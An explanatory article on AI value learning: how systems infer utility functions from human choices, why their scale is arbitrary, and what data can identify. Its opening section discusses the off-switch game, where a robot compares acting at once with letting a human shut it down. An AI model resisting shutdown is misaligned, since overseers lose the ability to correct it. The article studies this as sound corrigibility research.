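# Learning human values under uncertainty about the utility function, and the problem of scale

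## What value learning is and what a utility number means

Value learning is an approach to AI in which a system infers what people want from data, instead of receiving a fixed objective from its designers. The data may be a person's choices, actions, corrections or answers to questions. The system usually represents what it infers as a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that a higher expected number means a more preferred option. Data rarely settle which function is right, so the system assigns probabilities to several candidates. It has to combine these candidates to choose an action, but their numbers have no common unit, because a person's preferences don't determine the overall size of the numbers in each function.

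Designers turn to data because objectives are hard to write by hand. The online essay *What is ambitious value learning?* argues that small errors in a hand-written objective can lead to bad behaviour, whereas machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis among a vast number of them. It also distinguishes value learning from imitation, because a system that copies a person can at best match that person, while one that learns what the person cares about could pursue it more capably than the person does. Much of the technical work descends from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that look for the objective under which someone's observed behaviour would be close to optimal.

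Much of the case for keeping the system uncertain, rather than having it settle on its best guess, comes from work on off switches. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while a human decides whether to stop it. Suppose the robot gives an 80 percent probability to the plan being worth 10 to the human and 20 percent to its being worth −30, with switching off worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the human knows what she wants and stops the plan exactly when it is bad, waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore gains 6 by letting her decide instead of acting at once. A robot certain of the plan's value would gain nothing by waiting, and would lose if the human sometimes pressed the switch in error.

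The argument assumes that the human is fairly competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But the robot still needs to be uncertain about the human's utility function when she makes mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that when the human is only boundedly rational, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly models that uncertainty, rather than relying on a single prediction of the function.

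Researchers call this wider setting an assistance game. The human and machine share one objective, but only the human knows what it is. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the human and machine interact repeatedly.

Uncertainty changes the robot's behaviour here only because the robot can still learn more about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can learn nothing more about its objective behaves exactly as if its utility function were the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. This average assumes that the candidates' numbers are in the same unit, as did the earlier sum with 10 and −30.

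### From a ranking to a utility function

An outcome is a result that someone can care about, such as getting wet on a walk. A gamble yields one of several outcomes, each with a definite probability. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took utility to be an amount of pleasure or happiness, which would make a unit of utility a real quantity of something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, contemporary decision theorists typically treat utility as a measure of preference. Utility numbers then carry only as much information as those preferences do.

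Preferences supply at least ordinal information, a ranking of options that leaves out how strongly a person prefers one to another. An example in the encyclopedia shows why a ranking is not enough. A walker faces a 60 percent chance of rain. The best outcome is being dry without an umbrella, the second best is being dry but having to carry one, and the worst is getting wet. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 0.4 × 10 = 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 to 4. Sound advice therefore also needs cardinal information, which is how large one difference in preference is compared with another. Going from wet to dry with an umbrella is as big an improvement as getting rid of the umbrella under the first set of utilities, but half as big under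 the second.

The classic way to obtain cardinal information is to ask about gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when that chance is three quarters, and we assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, the gamble's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75, so Bangkok also has utility 0.75.

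However, nothing about the traveller required us to start from 0 and 1. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok's utility is 4.

| Way of writing the utilities | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Bangkok minus Amsterdam | Cardiff minus Bangkok | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 4u + 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 100u − 50 | −50 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 25 | 3 |

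Every row describes the same traveller. Her one answer about the gamble fixed the last column, where the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. The zero and the unit can still be chosen freely. Temperature works the same way. Fahrenheit is 1.8 times Celsius plus 32. A rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10 on either scale, but 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as 10 °C, since the same readings in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

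A positive affine transformation multiplies a utility function u by a positive number a and adds a constant b. This cannot change preferences over gambles. The expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so the gambles keep the same ranking.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when a person's preferences admit such a description at all. Their result rests on four conditions:

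- **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence.** If she likes B at least as much as A, she still does after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

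Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble as the preferences do. That function is unique only up to positive affine transformation, so multiplying it by a positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. Even an observer who knows every preference therefore can't determine the function's scale. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, one traveller may think the three cities range from living hell to a dream come true, and another may think they range only from bad to quite bad, yet both are indifferent at the same three-quarters chance.

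Real people do not always meet these conditions. The best-known failure is a puzzle the economist Maurice Allais posed in the 1950s. Suppose one ticket is drawn at random from 100. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many of them also prefer a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets to one that pays $2,400 on 34, where the other tickets pay nothing. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires 0.34·u($2,400) to exceed 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0) and the second requires the reverse. A system that fits a utility function to human choices is therefore fitting an idealization of them.

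Many AI problems unfold over time. For these, researchers usually define a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, often to the agent's action in a particular state of the world. The return is the sum of the rewards over a course of events, with later rewards usually counting for less. For example, at a discount factor of 0.9, three successive rewards of 1 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A policy specifies what to do in each situation, or the probability of taking each action, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Doubling every reward doubles every return but doesn't change which policy is best, so the scale of a reward function is also arbitrary.

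### Learning from choices

To infer candidate utility functions from data, a system needs a model of how people choose. Most work allows for mistakes by assuming that people choose better options more often, and much more often when the difference is large. If a system instead assumed that people always pick what they prefer, a single mistake would permanently rule out the true utility function.

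The standard version for pairs of options is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference in their utilities. The probability of choosing A is then 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))). This is 50 percent when the utilities are equal and 73 percent when A's utility is higher by 1.

People also differ in how reliably they act on a preference. Choice noise is how often a person's choices depart from their preferences, and modellers often express it as an inverse temperature β that multiplies the utility difference. For the same difference of 1, a β of 3 raises the probability of the better choice to 95 percent and a β of 0.2 lowers it to 55 percent. Some authors divide by a temperature instead, so a higher number means more noise, and readers need to check which convention each paper uses before comparing figures.

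The noise parameter can strongly affect how confidently a model predicts a user's choices. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on adapting language models to individual users, describes a user by weights on several dimensions of reward. It keeps the reward difference between any two outputs between −1 and 1. Without a temperature in the formula, the model could never assign a choice a probability above 73 percent, even for a user who always picks the better output.

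Given a choice model, the system updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the person's choice under that candidate, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the system does not yet know how the traveller feels about Bangkok. Bangkok has utility 0.75 under a "keen" candidate and 0.25 under a "lukewarm" one, with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 in both. The system starts at 50 percent for each candidate and assumes a β of 4. The traveller then chooses Bangkok over a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff, which is worth 0.5 under either candidate. That choice had a probability of 73 percent under the keen candidate and 27 percent under the lukewarm one. Because the candidates started out equally likely, these figures become their new probabilities. After three such choices, the keen candidate stands at 95 percent, if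 the traveller's errors are independent. How fast a value learner becomes confident depends heavily on what it assumes about human error. Had the system assumed a β of 40, a single choice would have taken the keen candidate above 99.9 percent.

Larger systems work the same way. The robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps a probability distribution over the human's possible goals and updates it after every human action. *The Missing Coefficients* applies the same method to a user's reward weights and temperature jointly.

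People can use the Bradley–Terry model without believing it is a true account of the mind. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because raters can often say with confidence which of two answers is better even when they can't say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions, which real data often violate: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between two numbers matters, judgments of different pairs are independent, and who does the judging has no effect.

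### The objection that values are not utilities

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a utility function leaves out most of what matters about human values. People act for reasons and think in terms of honesty, beauty or health, whereas a utility number records only that one thing ranks above another. A utility function also requires any two options to be either ranked or equal. But someone choosing between a free country where she risks poverty and a secure one without political freedom may find neither better, yet not consider them equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people show such gaps in their preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations.

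Gaps in a person's preferences, where she cannot compare two options, are a practical problem for a learner because they look like noise. She may choose differently between such options on different days, and Benavoli and colleagues proved that she will then appear irrational to the learner. If her choices split evenly, a Bradley–Terry learner will record a tie. Only further questions can distinguish a gap from a tie, since a small improvement to one option breaks a tie but need not close a gap.

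*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up the critique and traces the reliance on preferences to the economic theory that choices reveal them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) criticizes assistance games more directly, arguing that they allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has but not about whether the person has one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences change, so a snapshot of them may misrepresent longer-term commitments, and that a system that satisfies people's wishes may have shaped those wishes first.

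In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, the essay's author replies that contradictory behaviour does not rule out a utility function worth aiming at. If someone could rank all the courses of action open to an AI system from best to worst, there would be a utility function on which the top one is optimal. A commenter objects that this argument depends entirely on the word "best", which nobody has explained. That seems right, because the argument shows that a function exists but doesn't help anyone find it. Benavoli and colleagues take a middle course, keeping the learner and its uncertainty but dropping completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves allow that reward learning suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another, and much of what engineers now build is for such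 tasks. The objection to reward learning is much stronger against a system meant to learn everything a person values.

The problem of scale remains even if the traveller meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and one of the two candidates is exactly right. Both candidates put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 only to keep the arithmetic simple. Multiplying every number in the lukewarm candidate by ten leaves the preferences it describes over every gamble among the three cities unchanged, but makes it count for ten times as much in any sum across the two candidates.

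## Why averaging over candidate utility functions gives no definite answer

The most direct way to act on several candidates is to average over them. For each possible action, the system computes the expected utility under every candidate, multiplies each result by the candidate's probability and adds them up. Boutilier (2003) calls the total expected expected utility, because it averages once over outcomes and again over utility functions. If candidates 1 and 2 have probabilities p₁ and p₂, and action a has expected utility U₁(a) under candidate 1 and U₂(a) under candidate 2, then

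EEU(a) = p₁ × U₁(a) + p₂ × U₂(a)

with one more term for each further candidate. The system takes the action with the highest total.

Daniel Dewey proposed a rule of this kind for advanced AI in 2011. According to LessWrong's *Value learning*, he wanted to give an agent a pool of possible utility functions, with probabilities that depend on what the agent has observed. Software that asks users questions to make recommendations often works the same way. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes a Bayesian approach in which an option's value is its average utility over the candidate functions.

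Preferences determine neither the constant added to each candidate nor the candidate's scale. The constant does no harm, because adding 10 to every number in candidate 1 raises the total of every action by 10 × p₁, so the actions keep their order. This assumes that the system's actions can't change which candidate is right. If an action could make candidate 1 more probable, a large constant would make that action look better. Multiplying candidate 1 by 10 can change the order, because it adds most to the actions that have high utility under candidate 1. Boutilier warned that decisions made by averaging are sensitive to how one writes the utility functions down.

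### An example with three plans

Suppose an assistant has to pick plan A, B or C for a user. It gives candidate utility function 1 a probability of 0.6 and candidate 2 a probability of 0.4.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 (probability 0.6) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Candidate 2 (probability 0.4) | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

If candidate 1 is right, the user likes A best and is indifferent between C and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of A and a 30 percent chance of B. If candidate 2 is right, she likes B best and is indifferent between C and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of B and a 30 percent chance of A. The table contains no other information about her.

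Now multiply every number in candidate 2 by k. The preferences it describes stay the same, and the totals become:

- A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
- B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × k = 0.4k
- C: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7k = 0.42 + 0.28k

Plan A beats C when 0.6 > 0.42 + 0.28k, which is true when k is below 0.18/0.28, or about 0.64. Plan B beats C when 0.4k > 0.42 + 0.28k, which is true when k is above 0.42/0.12 = 3.5. C is best when k is between these two values.

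| k | A | B | C | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.56 | A |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | C |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.26 | C |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1.82 | B |

So each of the three plans is best for some value of k, and the user's preferences over gambles give no reason to pick one value over another. Even if the assistant knew its probabilities exactly, it could not tell which plan is best. Using the first table as it stands sets k to 1. This is as much a choice as setting it to 0.5 or 5, though it may look neutral because both candidates then run from 0 to 1.

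### Loudness

In *Loudness*, Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) showed that a candidate utility function's probability and scale affect the system's choices only through their product. Their short note is about a problem discussed at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group.

The derivation starts by separating the size of each candidate from its shape. Let m₁ be the lowest utility that any outcome has under candidate 1, and s₁ the distance from there to the highest. Every utility under candidate 1 is then m₁ + s₁ × n₁, where n₁ is a version of the candidate that runs from 0 to 1. The same goes for candidate 2. (A candidate on which the user is indifferent between all outcomes has a distance of 0 and drops out.) Writing N₁(a) and N₂(a) for the expected values of n₁ and n₂ under action a, the average becomes

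EEU(a) = (p₁m₁ + p₂m₂) + p₁s₁ × N₁(a) + p₂s₂ × N₂(a).

The bracket is the same for every action, so removing it changes no choice. Dividing what remains by p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ changes no choice either, because that is a positive number. This leaves

L₁ × N₁(a) + L₂ × N₂(a), where L₁ = p₁s₁ / (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂) and L₂ = p₂s₂ / (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂).

Fallenstein and Stiennon call L₁ and L₂ the loudness of each candidate. The two numbers add up to 1, as probabilities do, and they replace the probabilities in the average. The same steps work for any number of candidates.

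In the three-plan example, candidate 1 has a scale of 1 and candidate 2 has a scale of k, so the loudness of candidate 2 is L = 0.4k / (0.6 + 0.4k). Plan A is worth 1 − L, plan B is worth L, and plan C is worth 0.7 whatever L is. A is best if L is below 0.3, B is best if L is above 0.7, and C is best in between. These are the same thresholds as before, since a k of 0.64 gives a loudness of 0.3 and a k of 3.5 gives 0.7.

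Very different assistants can therefore behave identically. An assistant that gives candidate 2 a probability of 0.8 and a scale of 1 has a loudness of 0.8 for it. So does one with a probability of 0.4 and a scale of 6, or a probability of 0.1 and a scale of 36. All three choose B. An auditor who saw only their choices could not tell whether an assistant chose B because it thought candidate 2 was probable or because it gave candidate 2 a large scale.

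Fallenstein and Stiennon point out that loudness depends on how one chooses to standardize the candidates. It therefore isn't a degree of belief, although it looks like a probability. Suppose there is also a possible disaster, with utility 0 under candidate 1 and −9 under candidate 2, and none of the three plans risks it. With k at 1, the distance from worst to best under candidate 2 is now 10 instead of 1, and its loudness rises from 0.4 to 4/4.6, or 0.87. The standardized values of A, B and C under candidate 2 become 0.9, 1 and 0.97. The two changes cancel out, so the assistant still chooses C. Its beliefs haven't changed either, though the loudness of candidate 2 has more than doubled.

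Evidence changes loudness the same way it changes probability. If the user does something that is four times as likely under candidate 1 as under candidate 2, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of candidate 1 by four. The scales don't change, so the ratio of candidate 1's loudness to candidate 2's is also multiplied by four. If candidate 2's loudness starts at 0.7, it falls to 0.7 / (0.7 + 4 × 0.3), or about 0.37. Data can therefore determine how much loudness should change, but not what its starting value should be.

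The same unit is missing when we combine the preferences of different people. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that her preference between coffee and tea is twice as strong as his between beer and vodka. The main difference, according to Fallenstein and Stiennon, is that a value learner can hope to find out which candidate is right and drop the other. Alice and Bob have a conflict of interest, and no observation would show which of them is "right".

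### Whose preferences they are

Intuition might set the scales in some cases. Someone unsure between two moral views may feel that a given decision matters more under one than under the other. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that our intuitions often support such comparisons, but Fallenstein and Stiennon, who cite him, think it far from clear that they always do.

Fallenstein and Stiennon argue that the problem is worse when the system is learning another agent's preferences. The system then uses a utility function only because it describes the agent's behaviour, and any positive multiple of the function describes that behaviour equally well. So there is no reason to say that the agent's preferences would be "twice as strong" under one hypothesis about her as under another. An assistant may have good evidence for its probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but if k is arbitrary, so is the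 loudness. Fallenstein and Stiennon conclude that a designer might as well choose the loudnesses directly.

The argument is strongest if preference consists only of behaviour. A user who says that she would be mildly pleased by plan B, or devastated to miss it, seems to be reporting something that her choices among gambles over the three plans can't show. Her report could count as evidence about k, but only if the designer takes utility to measure strength of feeling as well as choice, an assumption that goes beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

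### What the average still rules out

Averaging still rules out any plan that scores lower than another at every scale. For example, an assistant that averages would never choose a plan D with utility 0.6 under both candidates, because D's average is 0.6 for every value of k, while C's is 0.7.

An option is on the Pareto frontier if no other option does better under one candidate without doing worse under another. A, B and C are on the frontier and D isn't. As long as every candidate has a positive loudness, the option with the highest average is always on the frontier, because an option that did better under one candidate and no worse under the others would have a higher average. The scales determine which point on the frontier the system picks.

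Critch and Russell (2017) also give the converse in *Servant of Many Masters*. They consider an agent that chooses on behalf of two people or organizations, called principals. If the agent may pick between policies at random, every policy on the frontier maximizes a weighted sum of the principals' utilities for some choice of weights. To prove this, treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities for the two principals. Random mixing fills in the straight lines between points, so the attainable points form a polygon with no dents. For any point on the polygon's outer edge, some straight line touches the polygon there without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. Critch and Russell also note that one can read the weights as probabilities, as if a weighted coin toss decided at the start which principal's problem the agent was in. With candidates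 in place of principals, these weights are loudnesses.

Suppose plan C had a utility of only 0.45 under each candidate. Neither A nor B is better than C under both candidates, yet C never has the highest average utility, however the candidates are weighted, because either A or B always averages at least 0.5. A coin toss between A and B has an expected utility of 0.5 under each candidate, so C is no longer on the frontier once the assistant may choose at random.

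The same paper also addresses how the weights should change over time. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports using a fixed weighted sum when the principals share the same beliefs. Critch and Russell show that fixed weights are not generally suitable when their beliefs differ. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Giving all of it to whoever guessed the colour correctly gives each an expected 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own estimate, so both prefer that arrangement. In general, the weight on each principal should grow when that principal's predictions come true, by a rule close to Bayesian updating.

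Candidate utility functions in value learning also make different predictions about what the user will do, so evidence changes each candidate's influence on the average in the same way that the rule for principals changes each principal's weight. But any starting weights lead to a policy on the frontier. A designer who requires only that the policy be on the frontier rules out D but still has to choose between A, B and C.

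The choice of scale doesn't matter if only one candidate is left. It also doesn't matter if one action is best under every candidate, because that action has the highest average at every scale. For example, a plan with utility 1 under both candidates would beat A, B and C for any value of k.

"Only one candidate left" must be taken strictly. Suppose evidence has reduced candidate 2's probability to 0.001. Its loudness still passes 0.7 once k exceeds about 2,300, and the assistant then chooses B because of a candidate it considers almost certainly wrong. More evidence raises the k needed for this, but no finite amount of evidence prevents it unless something else limits k. A limit would often be enough. In the original example, C is best for every k between 0.65 and 3.4, so a designer who could defend any range within those bounds would not need an exact figure.

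### The same problem in the study of beliefs

Decision theorists encountered the product of probability and scale much earlier, when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. If someone would rather stake money on one event than another, she presumably thinks it more likely. But this inference assumes that money is worth the same to her whichever event occurs. When it isn't, her utility is state-dependent, where a state is one way the world might turn out.

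*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a case that the game theorist Robert Aumann put to the statistician Leonard Savage in a letter. Mr. Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her, and an observer wants to learn from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. Suppose he puts the chance at 50 percent, but money would be worth only half as much to him without her. A bet that pays 1 if she lives is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to him, and one that pays 1 if she dies is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. He will therefore bet exactly like a man who thinks her chance of survival is two in three and values money equally in both cases. In another of Baccelli's examples, a political expert believes a certain politician will win an election, but she won't bet on it because she thinks the win would be such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her.

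An observer can detect some forms of state-dependence from a person's bets. Baccelli considers a Mr. Smith who would become more cautious about money if his wife died. As a result, his bets for small and large stakes imply different orderings of which events are more likely. If the state changes only the scale of a person's utility, their bets show no such inconsistency. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, observes that these scale factors have exactly the same effects as beliefs. The usual remedy is to assign the best and worst consequences the same utilities in every state, which Nau calls arbitrary and untestable.

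Expected expected utility has the same structure, with "which candidate is right" as the state. An observer who assumed equal scales would take the loudness of candidate 2 to be the probability the assistant assigns to it. Unlike Mr. Smith's observer, who doesn't know his probabilities, the designer of an assistant can read off the 0.6 and 0.4. But the designer doesn't have the scales, and so can't tell what the assistant ought to do with those probabilities.

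Economists have also studied people who are unsure about their own future tastes, which is closer still to value learning. A diner who doesn't know whether she will want steak or salad tonight may prefer a restaurant that serves both. In choosing a restaurant she is choosing a menu to pick from later, and her choice reveals something about the tastes she expects to have. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, proved that if the menus may include lotteries, and later tastes follow expected utility, such choices determine the set of possible later preferences essentially uniquely. They don't directly reveal how probable she thinks each preference is, which Sadowski (2013) describes as the standard indeterminacy of models with state-dependent utility.

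More data can remove this ambiguity. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, proved that a person's choices among menus, combined with a record of what she later picks from them, determine both the probabilities and the relative sizes of the utilities. For example, suppose the diner is indifferent between a restaurant that serves only steak and one that serves only salad. Then the probability that she will want steak, times her gain from getting it, equals the probability that she will want salad, times her gain from getting that. If she later orders steak on 60 percent of evenings when both are available, and correctly expected this when comparing the restaurants, getting salad on a salad evening must matter 1.5 times as much to her as getting steak on a steak evening, because 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5.

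The result is encouraging, but it depends on the diner choosing a restaurant before she knows her taste. In making that choice, she weighs one taste against the other. In value learning, the user usually knows what she wants, and only the assistant is unsure. She therefore never makes a choice in which she weighs candidate 1 against candidate 2, however long the assistant observes her.

### Is this just uncertainty about facts?

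A natural reply is that this is ordinary uncertainty, which people act under all the time and expected utility handles. Chris_Leong (2019) suggests in *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, that one kind of uncertainty could be converted into the other. If you discovered that apples were twice as valuable as you thought, you could pretend that you had received twice as many apples.

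Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the foundations of decision-making, answered with an example. Suppose you think it equally likely that a human life is worth the same as a chicken's life and that it is worth a million times as much. If you set the value of a human life at 1 under both hypotheses, a chicken's life averages about 0.5, so humans are worth about twice as much as chickens. If you instead set the value of a chicken's life at 1 under both, a human life averages about 500,000. Garrabrant concluded that you can treat uncertainty about the utility function like other uncertainty, but only after you have chosen what to hold fixed. Another commenter recognized the example as a version of the two-envelopes problem, an older puzzle about averaging ratios.

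The apple proposal skips that choice. Something can be "twice as valuable" only relative to something else whose value stayed the same. A commenter called cousin_it proposed money as the fixed reference, asking how much you would pay to save a human life under each hypothesis. Garrabrant replied that this just normalizes on the dollar. Cousin_it then suggested that the real common measure was effort, and ultimately pleasure and pain. That view of what value is may be right, but it is an addition to the two hypotheses, which cover only how humans compare with chickens.

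Under ordinary uncertainty, a person's choices can put her utilities in different outcomes on a common scale, which Garrabrant's example lacks. Take the walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. With her first set of utilities (10 for dry without an umbrella, 5 for dry with one, 0 for wet), she should switch to taking it when the chance of rain reaches 50 percent. Multiplying only the utilities that apply in rain by ten means the umbrella gains her 50 if it rains and loses her 5 if it doesn't, so she should switch at a chance of 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Anyone who knows the forecast and watches her for a few weeks can tell which set she has, because her choices trade rain against dry weather at known odds. The user in the three-plan example never makes a choice that trades candidate 1 being right against candidate 2 being right.

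So the reply works when the uncertainty is about facts. Suppose an assistant doesn't know whether to plan a fast route or a scenic one, because it doesn't know whether the user has a flight to catch. If it represented this as two candidate utility functions, it would have to choose k arbitrarily. But the user has a single set of preferences that covers both situations. She could say what chance of missing a flight she would accept for the scenic route, and her answer would fix the scale. A designer therefore has good reason to express as much of the uncertainty as possible in terms of facts like this. That still leaves uncertainty about the preferences themselves, such as how much she dislikes missing flights.

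### Normalized utilities in earlier work

Early work on learning utility functions fixed the scale by convention. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998) describes a method for advising pregnant women on prenatal tests. Asking each woman about all 22 outcomes in the model would have been slow, so the method grouped earlier patients' utility functions into clusters and used a few simple questions to place a new patient in one. To form the clusters, it calculated how much expected utility each patient in a pair would lose by following the plan that was best for the other, then averaged the two losses. That average makes sense only if both losses are in the same unit.

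Chajewska and colleagues acknowledged that utility functions can be compared only if they share a zero and a scale, and assumed that the functions in their database already did. A healthy pregnancy and baby, with full knowledge throughout that the child had no disease, had utility 1, and the woman's own death had utility 0. They said it was common practice to use death as the zero point, on the presumption that it is equally bad for everyone. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2005), a paper on asking users about complex products, likewise calls it customary to set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0.

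The presumption about death affects the results. Suppose a miscarriage is equally far below the best outcome for two patients, measured in some common unit, but death is ten times as far below the best outcome for the second patient as for the first. If a miscarriage has a normalized utility of 0.8 for the first patient, it has one of 0.98 for the second. Wrongly exposing the second patient to a risk of miscarriage then counts as one tenth of the loss from the same mistake with the first, and the clusters depend on these losses.

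## Finding out what the data can reveal

Conventions such as the one about death fill gaps in what the data can determine. To rely on them as little as possible, a designer first needs to know whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine a quantity and, if not, which changes to that quantity would go undetected. This is a question of identification. A real data set can't determine anything that unlimited data of the same kind can't.

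### A test of whether the data are enough

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test. A data source suffices for a task if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the task. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) the result of using R in the task. The source suffices if, for any two reward functions,

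f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

A learner only needs a reward function that serves its task as well as the true one would. Suppose the data are someone's complete ranking of walking routes. The ranking is enough to pick her best route, because any two reward functions that produce it put the same route on top. But it isn't enough to decide whether a safe route is better than a gamble between a lovely route and a flooded one.

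### Changes that the data may not detect

Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for a transition, which consists of taking action a in state s and reaching state s′. Skalse and colleagues describe what each data source leaves undetermined about R by listing the changes to R that would not affect the data.

The simplest is positive scaling, R₂ = c × R₁ for some positive number c.

Potential shaping moves reward from one step to another. It gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, with 0 for any state that ends the process, and sets

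R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose a courier earns 0 for going from the depot to the street and 10 for going from the street to the customer, with γ at 0.9. The return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the street has a potential of 5 and the other two places have 0, the rewards become 4.5 and 5, and the return is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. The courier gains by entering the street exactly what she loses by leaving it. In general, shaping lowers the return of a complete course of events by the potential of its starting state, whatever happens afterwards, so the best policy stays the same.

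Redistribution over successor states changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average. For every state and action, R₁(s, a, s′) and R₂(s, a, s′) have the same expected value over the next state s′. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 4 can become 104 and −96.

A monotonic change keeps the order of the rewards but can stretch or shrink the gaps between them. If it turns R₁ into R₂, then for any two transitions x and y, R₂(x) ≤ R₂(y) exactly when R₁(x) ≤ R₁(y). The version used here also keeps every reward of 0 at 0. For example, it can turn rewards of −10, 0 and 9 into −10, 0 and 11.

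The widest class of reward changes preserves only which actions are optimal. A change from R₁ to R₂ is optimality-preserving if there is a function Ψ of the state such that the expected value of R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) when a is optimal in s under R₁, and is lower, by any amount, for every other action. Ψ(s) is then the best return attainable from s under R₂.

### What each source leaves open

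The table gives the results of Skalse and colleagues for unlimited data about one known environment. The results hold if the person's choices match the model exactly and, in the rows with noise, if the learner also knows the noise parameter β. No source of data reveals the rewards of transitions that cannot happen.

| Data source | Changes left open | Does it fix the scale? | Is it enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
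|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any optimality-preserving change | No | Yes |
| Noisy behaviour, β known | Potential shaping, redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling; in some environments, any monotonic change that keeps 0 at 0 | No | Not always |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of fragments, β known | None | Yes | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole courses of events, β known | Shaping with the same potential for every starting state | Yes | Yes |
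| Choices between gambles over whole courses of events | The same shaping, and positive scaling | No | Yes |

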